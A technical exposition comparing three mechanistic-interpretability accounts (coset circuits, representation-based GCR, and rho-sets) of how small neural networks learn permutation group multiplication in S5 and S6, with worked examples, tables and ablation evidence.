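For a subgroup such as H₁, the cosets of a and b do not determine the coset of ab. But a network can still detect something narrower, such as whether ab sends 1 to 5. Since a acts first, this happens exactly when a sends 1 to the label that b sends to 5. The network therefore needs the label that a sends 1 to, which is given by the right coset of H₁ containing a, and the label that b sends to 5, which is given by the left coset of H₅ containing b. It can use subtraction to check whether the two labels are equal.

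Stander and colleagues illustrate this with an idealised neuron. If a sends 1 to i, the neuron's left weight is 6 − 2i, and if b sends j to 5, its right weight is 2j − 6, where i and j range from 1 to 5. The pre-activation is the sum of the two weights, 2(j − i).

| | b sends 1 to 5 | b sends 2 to 5 | b sends 3 to 5 | b sends 4 to 5 | b sends 5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a sends 1 to 1** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
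| **a sends 1 to 2** | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **a sends 1 to 3** | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **a sends 1 to 4** | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| **a sends 1 to 5** | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

Each cell covers 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of inputs. The weights cancel in the five cells on the diagonal, which are exactly the cells where ab sends 1 to 5. The neuron fires in the ten cells above the diagonal and not in the other fifteen.

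When the neuron fires, the product certainly does not send 1 to 5. Silence only raises the probability that it does from one fifth to one third, because five of the fifteen silent cells are on the diagonal. Since firing is the stronger evidence, Stander and colleagues prefer to interpret such a neuron as a signal that the product is outside the coset.

A second neuron with the input weights negated fires in the ten cells below the diagonal. The two outputs add to 2|j − i|, which is zero when the product is in the coset and positive otherwise. The pair is therefore an exact detector, although its positive outputs vary from 2 to 8 for reasons unrelated to the task.

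The weights need not be evenly spaced. The left weights can be any five different numbers, as long as the right weight for each matching coset is the negative of the left one. But if two of the numbers are close together, the neuron responds only weakly to some products outside the coset.

The same design works for any subgroup H and any conjugate subgroup K = g⁻¹Hg, which share the coset Hg = gK. If a is in the right coset Hx and b is in the left coset yK, then ab is in the double coset HxyK. Two double cosets of the same H and K are either identical or disjoint, and Hg is one of them. So for a given pair of cosets, either every product lies in Hg or none does. Each right coset of H has exactly one left coset of K for which the products lie in Hg. If H has n cosets, n of the n² pairs cancel, and a neuron with n different values fires on half of the rest.

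The sign neuron is the case n = 2. An example with n = 10 uses the subgroup of 12 permutations in S5 that either fix the labels 4 and 5 or swap them. Its right cosets group permutations by where they send that pair, which has ten possible destinations. A neuron built on this subgroup and one of its conjugates checks whether the product sends one given pair of labels to another. Stander and colleagues observed neurons of this type forming during training.

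### From 25 checks to one permutation

Choosing one subgroup from H₁ to H₅ for the left input and one for the right gives 25 combinations. The combination of Hᵢ and Hⱼ gives a detector that is silent if the product sends i to j and fires otherwise. A permutation sends each label to exactly one place, so five detectors are silent and twenty fire. The positions of the silent detectors give the product's permutation matrix, which uniquely determines the product.

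The output layer can use this code without assembling the matrix. Suppose whenever the detector for "i to j" fires, it lowers the scores of the 24 candidates that send i to j. None of the correct answer's five detectors fires, so its score stays the same. A wrong candidate sends at least two labels to the wrong place, so at least two detectors lower its score. The correct answer therefore has the highest score, even if the detectors differ in strength.

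If every firing detector lowers the score by exactly 1, a candidate's score is minus the number of labels it sends to the wrong place. This equals the standard character minus 4, so in this idealised case the coset circuit ranks the candidates in the same order as GCR does with the standard irrep.

With two neurons per detector, the full set takes 50 neurons, but 25 are enough if they all use the same five values. For example, let a = 21345 and b = 13245, whose product is 31245, and consider the wrong candidate 32145. The candidate sends 2 to 2 and 3 to 1, while the product sends 2 to 1 and 3 to 2. With the values from the example above, the neuron for "2 to 2" has a pre-activation of 4 and fires, while the neuron for "3 to 1" has a pre-activation of −4 and does not fire. Detecting one of the two errors is enough to lower the candidate's score. This works for every wrong candidate because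 its five pre-activations have the form 2(j − i), where i and j each run through all five labels. The pre-activations therefore add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all are zero.

Stander and colleagues note that the construction works for every subgroup of S5 except A5 (they must mean proper subgroups with more than one element). Detectors for a subgroup and its conjugates cannot distinguish two candidates that differ by an element shared by all the conjugates. These shared elements form a normal subgroup. For every proper subgroup of S5 except A5, that normal subgroup contains only the identity, so the detectors can tell all 120 permutations apart.

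The output weights fit this picture fairly well. Stander and colleagues correlated neurons' output weights across the candidates. The average correlation was 0.814 for neurons that detect the same coset and −0.002 for neurons whose subgroups are merely conjugate, about the same as for neurons in general. Exact detectors for two different cosets among the 25 would also be nearly uncorrelated, with an average of about −0.04. But the correlations within a coset varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.445, so some neurons that detect the same coset have quite different effects on the output.

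### Finding the cosets in the weights

The discovery began with the 115th neuron in one of the S5 networks. Stander and colleagues plotted a histogram of its left pre-activations and found that the 120 values clustered at a few points, each corresponding to a coset of F₂₀, the Frobenius group of order 20. If the five labels are the numbers 0 to 4, F₂₀ consists of the permutations that send x to mx + k modulo 5, where m is not zero. The four choices of m and five of k give 20 elements, so F₂₀ has six cosets in S5.

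To look for the same pattern in other neurons, they defined a measure of how far a function f on the group concentrates on the cosets of a subgroup H:

```
C_H(f) = ( Σ Var[f on one coset], summed over the cosets of H ) / Var[f on the whole group]
```

If f is constant on every coset, each variance in the sum is zero, so C_H is zero. If all cosets have the same average value, C_H equals the number of cosets. For a random function, C_H is close to this upper limit, averaging about 4.8 for H₁ and 5.7 for F₂₀.

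For the 115th neuron, the measure shows the pattern forming during training. At 100,000 steps, the variance of its left pre-activations was 5.23 and C_H for F₂₀ was 2.96. The variances within the six cosets therefore averaged 2.96 × 5.23 / 6, or about 2.6, so the cosets already accounted for about half of the neuron's variance. One coset stood out with strongly negative values, while the others were blurred. At 130,000 steps, the variance had risen to 9.06 and C_H was below 10⁻⁵. The typical standard deviation within a coset was then less than 0.004, compared with 3 over the whole group. The distribution changed little after that.

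A histogram shows that a neuron has discrete values but not which subgroup they correspond to. Since S5 has only 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455, Stander and colleagues could calculate C_H for every subgroup and pick the one with the lowest C_H.

The subgroup that contains only the identity has 120 cosets of one element each, so its C_H is zero for every function, and a meaningful search must exclude it. A neuron that is constant on the cosets of H₁ is also constant on the cosets of every smaller subgroup inside H₁. Because C_H sums the variances instead of averaging them, it penalises subgroups with many cosets. When a neuron's values are slightly noisy, this favours the largest subgroup that fits.

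At the other extreme, the whole group counts as a single coset and always gives C_H = 1, so the lowest value cannot exceed 1. This would explain why the median was about 1 before the networks generalised. The median fell to nearly 0 as the loss on unseen pairs became small.

Because C_H is a sum, it can be 1 or more even when dividing the group into cosets reduces the variance. Stander and colleagues interpret such a score as a sign of no reduction, which would be correct for an average but makes the threshold too strict for a sum. The 115th neuron, for example, scored 2.96 even though the cosets of F₂₀ explained half its variance. To score below 1 for F₂₀, a neuron must have less than a sixth of its variance inside the cosets.

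Nearly all neurons passed this strict test. Besides their 128 networks on S5, Stander and colleagues trained 100 networks on S6, with 256 neurons each. Over 99.2% of the neurons had a lowest C_H below 1, and most scored far lower. In the median S5 network, 104 of the 128 neurons scored below 10⁻⁵ and 86 scored below 10⁻⁷.

The networks varied in which subgroups they relied on. Every network had a few sign neurons and at least a few neurons for the subgroups that fix one label, such as H₁. When a network relied mainly on one type of subgroup, it was generally the type that fixes one label. Many networks used a mixture, often including subgroups that appeared in only one or two neurons. Some S6 networks also used subgroups that have the structure of S5 or A5 but do not fix any label. These subgroups exist because S6 has a symmetry that no other symmetric group has.

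Later work supports the observation. Wu and colleagues found concentration on cosets in all the networks they examined. McCracken, Wei and colleagues studied a different family of groups in *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication* and report that pre-activations concentrate on cosets or approximate cosets. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses the task and training set-up of Stander and colleagues and adds related tasks, such as predicting aba⁻¹ from a and b.

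### Removing neurons

A pattern can be common in the weights without producing the network's answers. To test whether this one does, Stander and colleagues removed every neuron whose lowest C_H was above some threshold and measured the accuracy of the remaining network.

| Neurons removed | Median number removed (of 128) | Effect on accuracy in the S5 networks |
|---|---|---|
| C_H of 1 or more | not reported | no change in 126 of 128 networks; the other two fell to 99% and 98% |
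| C_H of 10⁻⁵ or more | 24 | still 100% at the median and the 25th percentile |
| C_H of 10⁻⁷ or more | 42 | still 100% at the median, but many networks collapsed |

The result for 126 of 128 networks is weak evidence. If 99.2% of neurons score below 1, a threshold of 1 removes only about one neuron per network, and most networks could probably lose any one neuron without losing accuracy. The lower thresholds are more informative, because the median network lost a third of its neurons and still answered every pair correctly. The neurons that fit the coset pattern most closely were therefore enough.

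Stander and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, removing the neurons below each threshold, and concluded that the most concentrated neurons contribute most to performance. This result is hard to interpret because these neurons make up most of the network, and removing that many would damage it whatever algorithm it used. Neither version of the test shows how the neurons work together. To study this, Stander and colleagues ran further experiments in which they swapped the embeddings, flipped the signs of weights and replaced the ReLU with an absolute value.

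### What the account leaves unspecified

Cancellation on the right cosets does not guarantee correct answers. Wu and colleagues pointed out that many choices of left and right weights cancel when the product is in the coset, and some of these also nearly cancel when it is not. The account requires only that the output weights be lower for candidates inside the coset than outside it, and it omits the output bias.

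Wu and colleagues then proved that a coset circuit answers every pair correctly if it meets four conditions:

- Each neuron's input weights are constant on the relevant cosets and cancel exactly when the product is in the neuron's coset.
- Each neuron's output weight has a single value for all candidates outside the coset and lower values for all candidates inside it.
- The output bias is zero.
- There are enough cosets to single out every element of the group, and for each of these cosets, at least one neuron fires whenever the product is outside it.

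The proof follows the argument for the 25 detectors. A firing neuron never lowers the correct answer's score relative to another candidate's, and for every wrong candidate, at least one firing neuron lowers that candidate's score relative to the correct answer's.

Stander and colleagues did not measure how well their networks meet these conditions, and Wu and colleagues found that the networks they studied do not match the conditions closely. For example, the bias in those networks is roughly a multiple of the candidate's sign, as the two-neuron sign circuit requires, rather than zero.

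A network can also violate the last condition and still be correct. In the design with 25 single neurons, each coset has only one neuron, which is inactive for many products outside its coset. The design works because all 25 neurons use the same five values, so a candidate's errors cannot all fall on the inactive side. The coset account describes the values within each neuron but not how the values in different neurons should be related.

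## Where the two accounts disagree about the same evidence

Stander and colleagues copied the training set-up of Chughtai and colleagues, so the two teams reached different conclusions about the same kind of weights. They agree on a good deal. The logits correlate with characters, the weights concentrate on a few irreps, and the network fails without the parts that belong to those irreps. Stander and colleagues hold that cosets explain all of this equally well. The direct contradiction is about the matrices: outside the sign irrep, they found no lookup table of matrices in the weights and no matrix multiplication in the neurons. (They discussed the work with Bilal Chughtai during the project, and they thank Neel Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.)

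### Counting shared cosets

Suppose a network scores each candidate c by counting the cosets that contain both c and the product ab. Each permutation lies in five of the 25 cosets of the form "i goes to j", one for each label. Over these 25 cosets, the score of c is the number of labels that c and ab send to the same place.

The permutation abc⁻¹ applies ab and then undoes c, so it leaves a label in place exactly when ab and c agree on that label. The standard character is the number of labels left in place, minus 1. Therefore

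```
number of shared cosets  =  1 + χ(abc⁻¹)  =  1 + χ(c⁻¹ab)
```

The two characters are equal because c⁻¹ab is conjugate to abc⁻¹.

| Cycle shape of c⁻¹ab | Number of candidates c | Shared cosets | Standard character |
|---|---|---|---|
| identity (c is correct) | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| one swap | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| three-cycle | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| two swaps | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| four-cycle | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| three-cycle and a swap | 20 | 0 | −1 |
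| five-cycle | 24 | 0 | −1 |

Adding 1 to every logit doesn't change a network's answers, and Chughtai and colleagues subtract the average logit for each input pair before they measure correlations. Their test would therefore give identical results for a network that counts cosets and one that computes the standard character.

Other subgroups behave similarly. c and ab lie in the same left coset of a subgroup K exactly when c⁻¹ab lies in K, so the number of shared cosets is the number of conjugates of K that contain c⁻¹ab. This number depends only on the conjugacy class of c⁻¹ab, so it is a weighted sum of characters. For F₂₀ it is 1 plus the character of 5d-0, and for A5 it is half the sum of 1 and the sign character. Stander and colleagues prove a looser result, that this number correlates with a character if the Fourier transform of the cosets involves only one nontrivial irrep. The match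 is exact if all the conjugates count equally.

The part of the logits that characters miss is more informative, because real detectors are not equally strong. In the earlier example with evenly spaced values, a pair of neurons that fires outputs anything from 2 to 8. Suppose all 25 pairs lower their candidates' scores by these amounts. The score of a candidate c is then −2 times the sum of five distances, one for each label s. Each is the distance between the label that a sends s to and the label that b sends to c(s), where c(s) is the label that c sends s to. Over all candidates, this sum has variance 7.6, the number of shared cosets has variance 1, and their covariance is −2. The standard character therefore explains 2²/7.6, or about 53%, of the variance in the logits. Other spacings of the five values give between 25% and 57%.

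So a coset circuit should produce logits that characters fit only moderately well, and a fit of about half is typical of the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on S5, S6 and A5. When they replaced the logits of the main S5 network with the part that its two characters explain, the test loss fell by 70%, which they took as confirmation of GCR. But by the same calculation, this replacement doubles the narrowest margin between the correct answer and a wrong one, from 4 to 8, in the coset circuit with evenly spaced values, because it makes all the detectors equally strong. Either account would therefore predict an improvement in the loss.

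### A product matrix without multiplication

The disagreement about matrices is harder to settle, because Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from their neurons almost exactly, while Stander and colleagues could not find them. Writing a coset neuron in matrix notation shows that both reports can be true of the same weights.

Let P(a) be the 5 × 5 permutation matrix of a. The example neuron for "1 goes to 5" uses the five values v = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4). Its left weight is the value in position i if a sends 1 to i, which is row 1 of P(a) multiplied by v. Its right weight is minus the value in position j if b sends j to 5, which is minus v multiplied by column 5 of P(b):

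```
left weight   =    (row 1 of P(a)) · v
right weight  =  − v · (column 5 of P(b))
```

Each weight is therefore a weighted sum of matrix entries. Because the five values add up to zero, the trivial irrep drops out and only the standard irrep remains. The embeddings therefore pass the test that Chughtai and colleagues used, which checks whether they lie in the space spanned by the entries of the standard irrep. But each weight combines one row of a matrix into a single number, so the embeddings do not store the matrices themselves for a later step to multiply.

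Wu and colleagues later measured this collapse. A function in the standard irrep's block is a weighted sum of the 16 entries of ρ(g), and the coefficients form a 4 × 4 matrix. A general lookup table could have any coefficients. In the trained networks, the coefficient matrices of a neuron's left, right and output weights all have a rank close to 1, as they would if each weight depended on a single row or column in this way.

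A coset neuron only subtracts one number from another, so the product matrix appears in the neurons' outputs for a reason other than matrix multiplication. Matrix multiplication would compute the entry of P(ab) in row 1, column 5 by adding five products, one for each label k that could be the intermediate step between 1 and 5.

Now take all 120 input pairs that have the same product g. If g sends 1 to 5, the neuron outputs 0 for every one of them. If it doesn't, i and j run equally often through the 20 pairs of different labels, and the average output is 2. In both cases

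```
average output over all pairs with product g  =  2 − 2 · (row 1, column 5 of P(g))
```

Projecting a neuron's output onto functions of ab replaces each output with this average. The projection that Chughtai and colleagues applied before their change of basis would therefore turn each coset neuron into one entry of the product's permutation matrix, plus a constant. For the standard irrep, ρ(ab) can be recovered exactly from the 25 detectors. The output layer can use these entries as GCR describes, but the neurons do not get them by multiplying the entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b), because no neuron multiplies anything. The number of neurons is also no longer a difficulty, since 25 are enough for the comparisons.

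The coset neuron also accounts for the odd proportions in the neurons' outputs, including the 12.1% of the variance that has no role in GCR. Over the 25 equally likely combinations of i and j, the example neuron's output has a variance of 5.44. The part that depends only on ab is 0 one fifth of the time and 2 otherwise, so its variance is 0.64, or 11.8% of the total. The part that depends only on a and the part that depends only on b each make up 38.8%, and the remaining 10.6% belongs to none of these parts.

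We can compare this calculation with the published measurements, including those for two transformers that each used only one irrep. The S6 calculation uses six evenly spaced values instead of five and assumes that the irrep belongs to a subgroup with six cosets.

| Neurons | ρ(a) and ρ(b) together | ρ(ab) | None of these | Logit variance explained by the character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coset neurons with five even values (calculated) | 77.6% | 11.8% | 10.6% | 52.6% |
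| Transformer on A5, standard irrep only | 77.8% | 11.8% | 10.5% | 52.8% |
| Main S5 network, standard neurons | 76.7% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 79%, leaving out the sign part |
| Coset neurons with six even values (calculated) | 78.4% | 9.6% | 12.1% | 44.3% |
| Transformer on S6, one five-dimensional irrep | 78.5% | 9.6% | 11.9% | 44.5% |

For the two transformers, the agreement is probably too close to be an accident. It doesn't prove that their neurons are constant on cosets, since other functions could have the same proportions, but GCR doesn't explain these particular numbers. The main S5 network fits less well. Its 79% is above the 57% limit for detectors that all share one set of five values, so its neurons probably use several sets.

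### Subgroups and irreps do not pair up

Stander and colleagues also argue that the accounts cannot be equivalent, because subgroups and irreps do not correspond one to one. S5 has 156 subgroups and 7 irreps, and S12 has 10,594,925,360 subgroups and 77 irreps. The number of subgroups of Sn grows at least about as fast as 2^(n²/16), while the number of irreps grows roughly exponentially in √n.

Comparing the number of subgroups with the number of irreps exaggerates the mismatch, because a full set of detectors uses a subgroup together with all its conjugates, and the 156 subgroups of S5 form only 19 conjugacy classes. There are still more classes than irreps, so the two descriptions are not equivalent. This doesn't show that GCR is wrong, since several coset circuits could all be ways of carrying out GCR with the same irrep. In that case, the coset account would be a more detailed description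 of the same computation.

A single coset circuit that GCR has to count as two would make a better argument. Stander and colleagues offer an example using the subgroup of S5 formed by the ten rotations and reflections of a regular pentagon. They report that neurons built on this subgroup behave identically, even though they use the irrep 5d-1 in some runs and 5d-0 in others.

The algebra doesn't support this. The pentagon subgroup consists of the even permutations in F₂₀. In 5d-0, the vectors that the pentagon subgroup leaves unchanged form a single line, and all of F₂₀ leaves them unchanged too. A neuron that is constant on the pentagon subgroup's cosets and uses only 5d-0 must therefore also be constant on the cosets of F₂₀, which makes it an F₂₀ neuron. In 5d-1, the odd elements of F₂₀ reverse the sign of the vectors that the pentagon subgroup leaves unchanged, so a neuron's values on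 the two halves of an F₂₀ coset are negatives of each other. GCR is right to treat the 5d-0 and 5d-1 neurons as different, because the former detect sets of 20 permutations and the latter can detect sets of 10.

Stander and colleagues' evidence from the output weights is also weaker than it first appears. The weights are strongly correlated for neurons that detect the same coset, but not for neurons whose subgroups are merely conjugate. Since conjugate subgroups often share an irrep, they conclude that the network treats each coset, rather than each irrep, as a unit. But different entries of an irrep's matrices are orthogonal functions on the group. If GCR were correct and each neuron carried a particular combination of entries, output weights would be correlated for neurons with the same combination but not for neurons with unrelated combinations.

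The strongest objection to GCR is that it gives no reason to expect the coset pattern. In the trained networks, nearly every neuron takes only a few values, arranged by coset. A typical weighted sum of the 16 entries of the standard irrep takes a different value on each of the 120 permutations, and such sums would serve well as a lookup table.

### Why each neuron uses a single irrep

The coset account has a similar gap. Stander and colleagues attribute the concentration on irreps to the concentration on cosets, and they support this with a lemma about the Fourier transform of a function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup H. The simplest such function is 1 on H and 0 elsewhere. Its transform at an irrep ρ is

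```
Σ ρ(h), summed over all h in H   =   |H| · (projection onto the vectors that H leaves fixed)
```

The sum of ρ(h) over all h in H is zero if ρ has no nonzero vector that every element of H fixes. The sum over any coset of H is this sum multiplied by an invertible matrix, so it is zero too. Any function that is constant on the cosets is a linear combination of their indicator functions, so it can involve only the irreps in which H has a nonzero fixed vector. These are the irreps that make up the permutation representation of the group on the cosets of H.

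The lemma rules out some irreps but usually leaves several. Each nontrivial irrep accounts for the following share of the variance of the function that marks one coset.

| Subgroup of S5 | Number of cosets | Nontrivial irreps and their shares |
|---|---|---|
| A5 | 2 | sign 100% |
| H₁ | 5 | standard 100% |
| F₂₀ | 6 | 5d-0 100% |
| permutations that fix or swap 4 and 5 | 10 | standard 44%, 5d-1 56% |
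| even permutations that fix 1 | 10 | standard 44%, sign-standard 44%, sign 11% |
| pentagon subgroup | 12 | 5d-0 45%, 5d-1 45%, sign 9% |
| powers of a five-cycle | 24 | 6d 52%, 5d-0 22%, 5d-1 22%, sign 4% |

(The table in the paper reverses the two shares for the subgroup that fixes or swaps 4 and 5, and prints 1% for the pentagon subgroup's sign share. The dimensions of the irreps determine the values given here.)

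Wu and colleagues object that the lemma cannot explain why each neuron in the networks uses only one irrep. The lemma always allows the trivial irrep, since every subgroup fixes that irrep's vectors, but the neurons don't use it. For most subgroups, the lemma also allows two or more other irreps.

Weight decay can explain why the trivial irrep is absent, although the coset account doesn't include this explanation. If a neuron's left weights average m, the matching right weights average −m. Subtracting m from the left weights and adding it to the right weights leaves every pre-activation unchanged and makes the weights smaller, so weight decay should push both averages to zero.

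The mixing of nontrivial irreps is a more serious problem. If a neuron groups permutations by where they send the pair {4, 5}, the coset account allows any ten different values for the ten destinations. Apart from a constant, these values are the sum of a standard part and a 5d-1 part. In the standard part, each pair's value is the sum of two numbers, one for each of its labels. In the 5d-1 part, the values of the four pairs that contain any given label add up to zero. A neuron that uses only 5d-1 must meet this condition for all five labels, but a neuron can detect cosets without meeting it.

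Stander and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why the values are arranged so that all irreps but one cancel. They suggest that this may happen because training tends to favour wide margins. They also doubt that the irrep is connected to what the circuit does, which is hard to accept when the cancellation is so regular. This gap in the explanation matters less for networks that rely on the sign and on subgroups such as H₁, where only the trivial irrep has to cancel.

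### Too many circuits fit each description

Wu and colleagues also object that the coset account leaves too much unspecified. It does not fix a neuron's values, for example, and these can make a large difference. With the evenly spaced values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the 25 exact detectors give the correct answer a margin of at least 4. If the 2 becomes 3.9, every neuron still cancels on exactly the right cosets, but the narrowest margin falls to 0.2, so small errors elsewhere in the network could reverse the answer. For a given total size of weights, even spacing gives the widest possible margin in S5. This may be why even spacing fits the measured proportions so well, but it is an addition to the coset account.

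Wu and colleagues found that the output bias was large in the networks they trained. When they trained networks without one, the missing term reappeared in the output weights of every neuron. The problem therefore goes beyond the coset account's omission of one parameter. These freedoms later prevented Wu and colleagues from turning the account into a useful guarantee of accuracy.

GCR leaves even more unspecified. It describes a standard neuron's weights as combinations of the entries of ρ, with 16 free coefficients for each of the neuron's three functions, but does not identify which combinations let a ReLU produce ρ(ab). (The trace step is linear in the original account, although Wu and colleagues' summary of GCR has the ReLUs compute it as well.) Also requiring the left weight to be constant on the right cosets of H₁ reduces its degrees of freedom from 16 to 4.

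Lying in a single irrep's block does not imply being constant on a subgroup's cosets, or vice versa. The standard character lies in a single irrep's block, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it cannot be constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element. The function that is 1 on one coset and 0 elsewhere is constant on cosets, but it always has a component in the trivial irrep, so it cannot lie entirely in a nontrivial irrep's block. Wu and colleagues proved that a function with both properties must have the form aᵀρ(g)b, where a and b are fixed vectors and the matrices of ρ map b to vectors in a finite set. They built their own circuit from such functions.

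## The ρ-set account: vectors that the representation permutes

A neuron's weights are combinations of the entries of an irrep ρ, and Wu and colleagues found that these combinations come from a small set of vectors that the matrices of ρ permute among themselves. They called such a set a ρ-set. The matrices of the standard irrep of S5 send a typical vector to 120 different vectors, one for each permutation, but they send certain vectors to only five. Neurons built from those five vectors lie in a single irrep's block and are also constant on cosets.

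### Triangles, tetrahedra and five vectors in four dimensions

The simplest example comes from S3, whose 3 × 3 permutation matrices permute the coordinate vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting 1/3 from every coordinate gives b₁ = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and its two rearrangements, b₂ and b₃. The coordinates of each vector sum to zero, so all three lie in the plane on which the two-dimensional standard irrep acts. They have equal lengths and are 120° apart, so they are the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin. Each of the six matrices rotates or reflects this triangle onto itself.

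The same construction for S4 gives four vectors in three dimensions, the corners of a regular tetrahedron. For S5 it gives five vectors in four dimensions, with an angle of about 104.5° between any two. Wu and colleagues extracted a tetrahedron from the weights of a network trained on S4 and an icosahedron from a network trained on A5. The icosahedron has twelve corners, and its 60 rotations form a copy of A5.

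A finite group can send a vector to only finitely many places, so every vector belongs to some ρ-set, and the definition is informative only when the set is small. The elements whose matrices fix a vector b form a subgroup, the stabiliser of b. The number of vectors in b's ρ-set is the size of the group divided by the size of the stabiliser. For b₁ in S5, the stabiliser is H₁, which has 24 elements, so the set has 120/24 = 5 vectors.

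### The weights of one neuron and the sum over pairs

Up to scale, each neuron that uses an irrep ρ has these weights:

```
left weight     l(x) =    bᵀρ(x)a
right weight    r(y) =  − aᵀρ(y)b′
output weight   u(z) =  − bᵀρ(z)b′
```

The vectors b and b′ belong to the ρ-set and vary from neuron to neuron. The vector a need not belong to the set, but all neurons for the irrep share it.

For the standard irrep of S5, a is a list of five numbers that sum to zero. If b = bᵢ and b′ = bⱼ, the left weight is the number in a at the position x sends i to, and the right weight is minus the number in a at the position y sends to j. The output weight is −4/5 if the candidate z sends i to j and 1/5 if it doesn't. With a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), i = 1 and j = 5, this is the example neuron that Stander and colleagues built on H₁ and H₅, except that the formula also fixes the output weight.

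The formulas explain why the left and right weights follow cosets of conjugate subgroups. One can choose the matrices of ρ so that transposing ρ(x) gives ρ(x⁻¹), and the pre-activation is then

```
l(x) + r(y)  =  aᵀ( ρ(x⁻¹)b − ρ(y)b′ )
```

This is zero when ρ(x⁻¹)b and ρ(y)b′ are the same vector, that is, when ρ(xy) carries b′ to b. The elements that carry b′ to b form a right coset of the stabiliser of b, which is also a left coset of the stabiliser of b′. The two stabilisers are conjugate because b and b′ belong to the same set.

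A complete circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair (b, b′), including the pairs in which b and b′ are the same vector:

```
f(z | x, y)  =  − Σ  bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU[ bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′ ],   summed over all b and b′
```

For the standard irrep of S5, the sum has 25 terms. Trained networks often have several neurons for the same pair, but the neurons' strengths add up to about the same total for every pair. The network's logits are the sum of the outputs of the circuits for the irreps it has learned.

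The sign irrep fits the same pattern, with the ρ-set {1, −1}. The four ordered pairs from this set give the four kinds of sign neuron in the main network of Chughtai and colleagues, with the correct signs in the output weights.

### Removing the inputs from the formula

The formula for f contains x, y and z separately, but a change of variables combines them. Let p = ρ(x⁻¹)b and q = ρ(y)b′. Then

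```
bᵀρ(x)a   =  pᵀa
aᵀρ(y)b′  =  aᵀq
bᵀρ(z)b′  =  pᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)q
```

Because ρ(x⁻¹) permutes the ρ-set, p takes each value in the set exactly once as b does, and the same is true of q and b′. Summing over p and q therefore gives the same total as summing over b and b′:

```
f(z | x, y)  =  − Σ  pᵀρ(w)q · ReLU[ aᵀ(p − q) ],   where w = x⁻¹zy⁻¹
```

The inputs now appear only in w, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. Wu and colleagues call a function with this property bi-equivariant. Changing the inputs rearranges the network's 120 logits among the candidates but does not change their values. The margin between the correct answer and the best wrong one is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so testing one pair is enough. Wu and colleagues later used this fact to compute guarantees of accuracy.

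The change of variables requires every pair to have the same a and the same total strength. If each neuron had its own a, the relabelled sum would still depend on which neuron each term came from, and hence on x and y.

The architecture doesn't force bi-equivariance, since the network receives the group elements as arbitrary one-hot vectors. To measure it, Wu and colleagues grouped input pairs by their product and, within each group, compared the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit to its average. An exactly bi-equivariant network scores zero. They describe the trained networks as approximately bi-equivariant, although this measure doesn't cover the logits of wrong answers.

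The character score in GCR and the number of shared cosets are also bi-equivariant, so bi-equivariance alone doesn't distinguish the three accounts. However, the character score and the number of shared cosets depend only on the cycle shape of w, whereas the ρ-set circuit can give different logits to two candidates for which w has the same cycle shape.

### A worked example in S3

Let a = (1, 0, −1), and take the inputs x = 213 and y = 321, whose product is 231. The nine neurons have these pre-activations:

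| | b′ = b₁ | b′ = b₂ | b′ = b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b = b₁** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **b = b₂** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **b = b₃** | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The zeros are in the positions 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, which are the three moves that the product 231 makes. Three neurons fire. The neuron for "1 to 1" lowers the score of every candidate that makes this move by 1, the neuron for "2 to 1" lowers scores by 2, and the neuron for "2 to 2" lowers them by 1. (The output weights also contain the constant 1/3, which adds the same amount to every candidate.)

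| Candidate z | Its moves that a firing neuron penalises | Logit relative to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 231 | none | 0 |
| 132 | 1 to 1 | −1 |
| 321 | 2 to 2 | −1 |
| 123 | 1 to 1 and 2 to 2 | −2 |
| 213 | 2 to 1 | −2 |
| 312 | 2 to 1 | −2 |

Any other pair of inputs gives the same six numbers in a different order. The logit is 1 below its maximum when w swaps labels 1 and 2 or labels 2 and 3, and 2 below when w swaps labels 1 and 3 or is either three-cycle. A character would give all three swaps the same score. The standard character explains 80% of the variance in these six logits. The rest comes from the differences among the swaps and from one swap having the same logit as the three-cycles.

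If two numbers in a are equal, as in a = (1, 1, −2), swapping their labels leaves a unchanged, so the correct answer ties with a wrong one. More generally, for the standard irrep of any symmetric group, the margin is the smallest gap between two numbers in a. The ρ-set account therefore doesn't guarantee a good margin, but it shows that the margin depends only on the spacing of a single list of numbers that all the neurons share.

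### Why the correct answer has the highest score

Wu and colleagues proved that, for any choice of a, no answer has a higher logit than the correct one if the permutation representation on the ρ-set consists only of ρ and trivial parts. In S5, this covers the standard irrep, whose ρ-set has five vectors, and 5d-0, whose smallest ρ-set has six. For the other irreps, they gave a heuristic argument. Neurons with p = q are always silent, and pᵀq is largest for these pairs, so the identity avoids the largest penalties.

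A short calculation extends the result to every nontrivial real irrep and every ρ-set that the group permutes transitively. Let v₁, v₂, … be the vectors of the set in decreasing order of their dot product with a. Let δₖ = aᵀ(vₖ − vₖ₊₁) be the gap between consecutive dot products, and let Tₖ = v₁ + … + vₖ. Then ReLU[aᵀ(vᵢ − vⱼ)] is the sum of the gaps between vᵢ and vⱼ if i < j, and zero otherwise. The gap δₖ therefore contributes once for each pair with i ≤ k < j.

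The sum of the whole ρ-set is zero, because every matrix of ρ leaves this sum unchanged and a nontrivial irrep has no nonzero vector with that property. The vectors after the first k therefore add up to −Tₖ, and the logit becomes

```
f  =  Σ  δₖ · Tₖᵀρ(w)Tₖ,   summed over k
```

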